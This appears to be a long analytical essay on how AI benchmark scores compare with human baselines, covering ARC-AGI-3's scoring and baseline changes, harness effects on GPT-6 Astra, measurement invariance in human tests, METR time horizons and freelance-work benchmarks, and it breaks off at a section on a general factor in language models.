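Even a well-run human test can give a misleading baseline if the answer key is wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks about topics such as moral judgment, irony and social situations. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. When people had to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, the figure was 45%, which is worse than guessing. A model that had learned the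 official answers could score far above the average person on that benchmark by giving answers that most people disagree with. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics, so this is less of a worry for mathematics or for puzzles with definite solutions.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline, is a good case to examine because ARC Prize has published so much of the human data.

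The benchmark has 135 small games: 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and 55 are for a competition and kept more secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. The instructions amount to "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In the game cd82, for example, the player must discover how to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. The public games have six to ten levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the controls.

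ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the number of participants as 486, while its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. They were members of the public with a range of ages, jobs and levels of education. ARC Prize didn't select them for skill at puzzles or try to make them representative of the population.

Each person received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They tried about nine games, with one attempt at each. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game, and they had to stop after 30. They got the same prompt and list of possible actions as the AI systems, and nobody told them the study had anything to do with AI.

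The bonus seems to have led some people to rush through many games and abandon the difficult ones. ARC Prize excluded those sessions from its analysis, and it counted a session as an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions. Both rules probably make the human results look a little better than they would if every session were counted.

ARC Prize also required that people be able to solve each game. It tried out 414 candidate games, and if fewer than two people finished one, the developer had to revise it or drop it. The rule suits a test meant to find things people can do and machines can't, but it excludes games that only machines could solve, so the benchmark can't serve as a neutral comparison of the two.

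### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions the machine needs to complete each level. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the machine took, then:

level score = (h / a)²

ARC Prize's documentation gives three examples for a level with a baseline of 10 actions. A machine that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores (10 / 100)² = 1%. The last example can't occur in an official test, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and a model that needed 100 actions would score 0%.

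Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a machine completes the first three in 10, 20 and 20 actions. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 15%

The machine completed 60% of the levels but scored 15%. A level score can go up to 115%, so unusually efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another. But the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A machine that completes the first four of five levels gets at most 10 / 15, or 66.7%, no matter how few actions it uses.

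ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try everything until something works. Without squaring, a machine that took twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that squaring punishes results below the human level too heavily while the cap hides results above it, so the score is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a machine matches people. That overstates the problem a little, since the score still separates 20% from 60%, but it's a useful warning against reading scores as proportions of human ability. A machine that completed every level with 41% more actions than the baseline would score about 50%, though few people would call it half as good as a human.

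Under this rule, a model can reason for any length of time between two actions without losing points. People could also stop and think, but only within their 20 to 30 minutes.

### The baseline changed after launch

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. Critics said this was much too demanding for something described as the human level. ARC Prize then changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, and recorded the switch in its change log. It used the new rule in the 20 April version of its technical report and again when it described the baseline in September.

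Suppose four people complete a level in 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The baseline is 12 under the old rule, which used the second-best count, and 15 under the new one, because ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even. A machine that needs 15 actions would have scored 64% before the change and scores 100% after it. If only two or three people complete a level, the baseline is the second-best count under both rules.

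ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because luck had too much influence on the old one. In at least one game, an early choice could make it impossible for a player to finish in the fewest possible actions. ARC Prize estimated that the new baseline and a higher cap on level scores, introduced at the same time, together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

The new baseline is still well above the typical participant, because the median only includes people who completed the level. If four of ten players complete a level, the baseline is the third-best player's result. So when Astra beats the baseline on a level like that, it has beaten a player who was well above average.

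### "Humans can solve 100%"

According to ARC Prize's technical report, people can solve 100% of the games, whereas the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, not that anyone finished them all or that most people finished any particular one.

The published results for the 25 public games show how far apart these are. Here are some of them:

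| Game | People who played | People who finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| s5i5 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Only six of the 25 games were finished by more than half of their players. Two finishers also isn't strong evidence that a game is easy. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of ten players would finish it (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹).

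The 100% and 1% figures also measure different things. The human figure is the share of games that at least one person finished, while the AI figure is a score that accounts for efficiency. momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get the result it wanted, and estimates from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

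We can roughly check that estimate using five public games that had exactly ten players each, because ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. In ka59, which has seven levels, three players completed every level and the others completed 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Someone who completes six levels can score at most 21 / 28 = 75%, and the same calculation for all ten players gives an average of at most 44%. The limits for the other four games are 46%, 71%, 74% and 100%, so the average across the five games is at most 67%. The real average must be lower, because some players used more actions than the baseline.

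A typical person would therefore probably score around 50%. That is far below 100%, but still at least 50 times the best AI score in March. ARC Prize was right that the gap was huge, though it overstated how well a typical person does.

The same correction makes later AI scores look better. A system that scores 60% has probably already passed the average participant, even though it may seem well short of the human level. This comparison is only approximate for Astra, which ARC Prize scored on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones for both people and AI, but its testing policy describes them as harder. If the technical report is right, the average person would do even worse on the games that Astra played.

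### From below 1% to 99.9%

The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next models did no better. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings to find out why. The models often identified what an action did but not what it was for. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with an incorrect explanation of the controls, that clicking teleported its character, then got stuck on the second, where the mistake mattered.

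| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

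The two columns exist because of a dispute about the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past actions and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. In long games, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

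OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and used a feature called compaction to compress the early part of a long game instead of deleting it. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

Other groups went much further by designing harnesses specifically for these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Their system reran any game with a score below 80, using a different model or setting, and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) built an agent system that raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

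ARC Prize keeps results from specially designed harnesses off its official leaderboard because the people who build them can put their own understanding of the games into the software. In one early test, a harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

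### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize tested Astra in two ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. These features weren't designed for the games, and any developer using OpenAI's models can turn them on.

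ARC Prize ran the test at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness. The small differences within the adapter column probably don't mean much, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

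Astra's score with the adapter seems the fairer one to compare with the human baseline. Using the Standard harness is a bit like forgetting everything between moves except what you wrote in a notebook, while the people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness, because it provides all the necessary information and the model is free to take good notes.

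A third set-up, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize doesn't treat this as a like-for-like comparison with its human participants, who had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad.

Confusing the two harnesses also exaggerates how quickly AI has improved. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including one that the technology site TNW later corrected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase between two models released in the same year. For scores with retained reasoning, the nearest comparison is between Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 99.9%, but OpenAI measured Sol on the public games and ARC Prize measured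 Astra on the semi-private ones.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra was less efficient than people in terms of cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The technical report acknowledges that efficiency could also refer to time, computing power or risk, and calls its decision to count only actions "opinionated". Counting actions captures how much experience a player needs to learn a new game, which is what ARC Prize most wants to measure. But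 if "as efficiently as a human" includes cost, Astra has not met that standard.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

When ARC Prize published its human data, before Astra, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It reasoned that a system with general intelligence could learn these games as people do, and no AI system could then do so. Astra now can, so this argument no longer applies to it, at least with the adapter. ARC Prize's remaining reason for not calling Astra AGI is that the real world is more open-ended than these games. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

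ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, which weakens the charge that this is another case of moving the goalposts. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, could be more open to that charge. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027 and that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The choice of human baseline will matter even more there. If ordinary people can do the tasks, as ARC Prize required for the games, a machine's failure would show that it lacks something most people have. But a machine could fail tasks that only unusually inventive people can do and still be ahead of the average person.

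## What a human test measures when a machine takes it

Beating a well-chosen human baseline shows that a system is better than those people at that test. Matrix puzzles matter little in themselves, so people who cite an IQ score as a sign of AGI are using it to infer much broader ability. That inference is often reasonable for a human test-taker, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the questions look very different. The g factor summarises this pattern. People's scores also help predict their later performance at school and work. Psychologists' estimates of the correlation between mental ability tests and job performance mostly lie between about 0.3 and 0.5.

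To turn a correlation *r* into a prediction, we multiply:

predicted z at work = r × z on the test

Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above average on the test. With a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 between IQ and job performance, we would expect them to be 0.6 to 1 standard deviations above average at their job, ahead of about 73% to 84% of the people who do it. This is a loose prediction, because even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in performance.

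GPT-6 Astra's IQ score of 151 is 3.4 standard deviations above the human average. Using the formula that predicts people's job performance from their IQ, we would predict that Astra outperforms 85% to 96% of the people in a typical job. But the formula relies on a correlation measured in people, so it only works for Astra if the test measures the same thing in Astra as it does in people, or if high-scoring models are good at work for some other reason.

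### Two routes to the same score

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. To assess it, psychologists check whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability, whether the scores predict later performance, and whether they correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability but not on tests of unrelated ones.

A test can pass all these checks for one group and fail them for another. Suppose Ana and Ben each hear 12 digits and repeat them backwards without a mistake, Ana in her head and Ben by writing them down. They get the same score, but only Ana's is evidence that she could remember a phone number while doing something else.

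Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, describe the relationship between an ability and a score with a standard equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score, ξ is the test-taker's true ability and ε is random noise. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises when ability rises by one unit, and α is the score of someone whose ability is at the zero point. Suppose that people who work in their heads recall 6 + 1.5ξ digits on average, where ξ is measured in standard deviations from the mean. Ana's 12 digits then suggest ξ = 4, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. For people with a pen and paper, the equation might be 12 + 0 × ξ. Ben would get 12 whether his memory was excellent or terrible, so his score can't be used to estimate it.

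Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues use, a test is invariant for a group *g* if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with the same true ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. The pen breaks this condition. So, probably, does a prompt that keeps the digits in front of a language model throughout a memory test, as happened when models took the Wechsler test.

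A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings match. Suppose one group gets a hint worth two digits, so its equation is 8 + 1.5ξ. Comparisons within that group are still sound, because a better memory raises the score by the usual amount. But someone in that group with an average memory will appear 1.3 standard deviations above average when compared with people who had no hint. The claim that a model beats the average person compares two groups, so it needs the stronger condition.

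Machines have long reached human scores by unusual methods. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses it to illustrate how a developer who can see the tasks can work out their general form and program the solution. A high score then reflects the developer's intelligence rather than the program's. Nobody wrote the rules of matrix puzzles into Astra by hand, but training on thousands of similar puzzles could have a similar but weaker effect, as could the presence of test questions in its training data.

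### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to evaluate AI with tests developed specifically for it instead of human tests. They compare giving a language model an IQ test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

They argue that test publishers choose and calibrate questions using a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the loadings that hold for people may not hold for it. They also argue that the ability or trait itself may not apply to a model. Psychologists developed the idea of extraversion, for example, by observing people who have bodies and social lives. Even if a model's answers fitted the equation, "extraversion" might be the wrong name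 for whatever the test measured.

They also complain that many studies couldn't have failed. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, human averages tend to be near the middle. Half the statements may be reversed, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the first kind and 2 on the second, so its average is 3, close to a typical human average. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some models do repeat the same answer like this, and that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't vary in the same patterns as people's.

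This complaint doesn't apply to IQ tests in the same way. A model that picked the same option for every matrix puzzle would score about as badly as one that guessed, and early models did fail these tests. Most of the paper's direct evidence against invariance concerns personality and attitudes, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning.

They also argue that a correlation between benchmarks isn't enough to show that the benchmarks measure intelligence. Suppose models that do well on other "intelligence" benchmarks also do well on a new one called IntelliBench. The common factor might only be the amount of computing power used to train the models, and if the older benchmarks didn't measure intelligence, correlating with them would count against IntelliBench. Sühr and colleagues think a test of "machine intelligence" should also correlate with the things that intelligence correlates with in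 people.

Testing for invariance is hard, however, because it takes a large sample of both people and models. Researchers estimate the equation separately for each group and see whether the numbers match. Sühr and colleagues admit that no one has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, or whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of the same few. Nobody has shown that an IQ test is invariant between people and models, so we usually don't know whether it is.

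### A task solved is a task solved

The best reply comes from Chen and colleagues, who argue in the case of general intelligence that we infer people's abilities from what they do, so we should accept the same evidence from a machine. If a system solves all 35 puzzles, it can solve puzzles like those, whatever is going on inside it. The heart-rate analogy looks weak on this view, because Astra does solve the puzzles, whereas a robot arm has no pulse.

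I think this reply is right, but only about the task itself. We can say that Astra solves hard matrix puzzles without a theory of measurement, but we need one to conclude that Astra is good at reasoning and so will cope with a job that requires it, because we are then using the puzzles as a sign of something else. Ben's 12 digits are likewise a real achievement if we want someone to write down digits and read them backwards.

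Sühr and colleagues discuss a related defence of benchmarks by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who credits them with driving progress in machine learning. When researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. So a benchmark can reliably rank models even if their scores mean little. Sühr and colleagues accept this but say it holds only for models trained on the same data. People and language models learned from very different experience, so a model could do better than people on one task and worse on another.

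Language models that passed the bar exam still invented court cases, and a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI. Sühr and colleagues blame such misplaced trust in AI partly on the publicity for models' exam results.

### What 445 benchmarks measured

Benchmarks written for language models have these problems too. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of such benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts answer a list of questions about each one.

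| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

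Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts that researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness". And 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were already available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggled with at the time.

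The percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also ends in 2024, before most of the benchmarks that companies now use for their newest models appeared. Still, if fewer than one benchmark in ten contains whole tasks from real life, as the last row of the table suggests, claims about AGI require a separate check of whether high scores carry over to real life.

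### Astra on different kinds of task

OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for a wide range of tasks. It doesn't list human scores for the four below, so the last column is a rough guess.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | How a person would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% | Most people would solve none |
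| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer, with credit for partly finished ones | 65.7% | 72.6% | An experienced office worker could probably do many of them |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use, in OpenAI's classification | 53.6% | 59.3% | Unknown |
| AutomationBench | Professional work, in OpenAI's classification | 18.1% | 41.4% | Unknown |

Each benchmark has its own level of difficulty, so the percentages in the Astra column don't quite show that the model is very strong at mathematics and weak at office work. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be superhuman if skilled workers scored 30%, but poor if they scored 95%. The OSWorld figure also comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it may not match the score on the full benchmark.

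The first two rows suggest an uneven profile by human standards, even though we have only a rough idea of how people would score. Someone who could solve 97.6% of a set of research-level mathematics problems could almost certainly finish most ordinary jobs on a computer too, but Astra misses more than a quarter of the available credit on such jobs.

OpenAI tested how accurately its models could transcribe printed sheet music for string quartets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Astra got 0.84 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.19, although Sol had already scored 136 on Maxim Lott's offline IQ test, working from pictures. Sol's IQ score did not predict how badly it would read music, and the weakness had largely gone a few months later.

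The test scores don't distinguish well between the best models either. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both got every puzzle right on the Mensa Norway test. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench, ten points behind Astra, but beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Results from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, are also mixed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering.

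### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

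METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. Each model gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A simple version is:

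P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. Solving for P = 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/b). With an *h* of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is 10 hours if *b* is 1 and about 4 hours if *b* is 0.6. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

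GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

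At 80% reliability the horizon is shorter. The writer Ramez Naam puts the best model's horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). He estimated this from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rather than from METR's tests.

All of the longest horizons are uncertain. METR warned in May that its earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. That set had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. The ratings for the other 26 were estimates.

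Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so most adults would fail nearly all of them, and Astra is far ahead of the average person on them. Even the comparison with experts slightly understates the models' performance, because METR, like ARC Prize, leaves out the people who failed. If half the experts who tried a task gave up, a model that succeeds half the time has matched their success rate.

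But METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work. The people it hires start each task without background knowledge, like a new freelancer, whereas an employee knows the project and the people involved. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can mark. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically.

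### Work without an answer key

The November update tested some of this messier work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its own researchers then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same article, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the lack of useful designs unless the bar is lower than being useful to METR, but the models have clearly improved at the task.

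*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents perform on work that its own staff give them. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after its training).

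Naam compares these internal results, and similar ones from Google, with the horizons expected from benchmarks. For the same models at 80% reliability, he calculates that the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His figure of 26.7 hours for the best model in September is 133 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

The agents fail one in five tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, yet they finish nearly half of those that take two to four hours. METR's kind of curve can produce both results because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 0.6, the chance is 80% at 12 minutes and 44% at three hours.

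The exact ratios deserve some scepticism because Naam divides an extrapolated number by a measured one. Naam also considers the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If one request in ten is impossible, even a perfect worker succeeds only 90% of the time, and a threshold of 80% becomes much harder to reach. Correcting for these problems could shrink a ratio of 33 a lot, but I doubt it could bring it down to 1, especially as Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

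### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers have done for money. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

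When the index came out in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. OpenAI's o3 had scored 136 on the public Mensa Norway test in April of that year. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, cover three newer models, and The Decoder gives the figures:

| Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
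|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in eight months, partly because the Center for AI Safety improved the software around the models for the new tests. All of these models are older than Astra.

A rate of 16.1% means that Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. An adult picked at random would probably do worse and score close to zero, because hardly anyone can design a building, animate a video and analyse a data set to a standard that a client would pay for. But clients hire people who have learned the job, and a person with ordinary ability can learn one of these jobs in a few years and then do it well nearly every time.

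GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, and APEX-Agents also consist of economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both along with the Remote Labor Index. They expect systems that score higher on these benchmarks to be more useful. But they don't think even a very high score would show that a system could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the materials, and that work is a large part of many jobs.

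Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on its Capabilities Index and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's staff are researchers, so this is another demanding comparison, and many people would fail it too.

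### Is the gap closing?

A score above the human average predicts that a model will do well on similar tests, but it has been a poor predictor of how well the model does ordinary work. The formula at the start of this section would have placed o3, which scored 136, ahead of about 76% to 88% of the people in a typical job. That same year, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of freelance projects. Those projects are harder than many jobs. The most direct check would be to put a model in an ordinary job for several months beside an average employee trained for it, and no test here does that. But Epoch AI's trial and OpenAI's internal results agree with the freelance results, and it would be surprising if they were all misleading.

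Performance at work is improving fast, though. The AutomationBench score more than doubled from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons have also risen steeply. IQ scores could reflect almost none of this improvement because they were already near the top of the scale when the best agents could do hardly any freelance work.

There is less agreement about how fast the gap is closing on tasks that a computer can't check. Companies can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can mark millions of attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in those two areas, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October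 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Both can be true, since models can get better at real work while their test scores improve even faster.

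## Placing models on a single scale of ability

A model's scores on a matrix test, a mathematics benchmark and a set of freelance projects can suggest very different levels of ability. People who want a single measure combine many results into one number, as psychologists do with IQ. How much that number means depends on how strongly the separate scores correlate, among people and among models.

### Why one number works fairly well for people

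Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain a set of correlations like this with a few underlying variables, called factors. In the simplest case there is only one factor, and each test has a loading λ, which is its correlation with that factor. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings:

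r = λ₁ × λ₂

If every test has a loading of 0.7, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.49, and the factor accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in each score. Real results are less uniform, but the largest factor, called the g factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

The correlations also limit how uneven a person's scores are likely to be. If two tests use the IQ scale and correlate at 0.5, the difference between someone's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 15 points. A score of 145 on the first test and 70 on the second is a gap of five standard deviations, which we would expect in about one person in 3.5 million. Averaging a person's scores therefore rarely hides a gap that large.

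### Is g a cause or a summary?

Charles Spearman, who first described g in 1904, came to think of it as a kind of mental energy that people use on every test. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any common cause. If the mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, so their correlation will be about 25 / 50 = 0.5, close to what psychologists find. Factor analysis would extract a strong general factor from these scores even though nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

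In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities correlate because they help each other develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, which gives the child more material to reason about.

Psychologists can predict people's performance without knowing which of the three theories of g is correct, because the correlations are the same on all of them. The question matters more for machines. If g is a single cause, a machine with a lot of it should do well at almost everything, but if g is a summary of many abilities that tend to occur together in people, a machine could have the abilities that a particular set of tests uses and lack the others.

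### A general factor in language models

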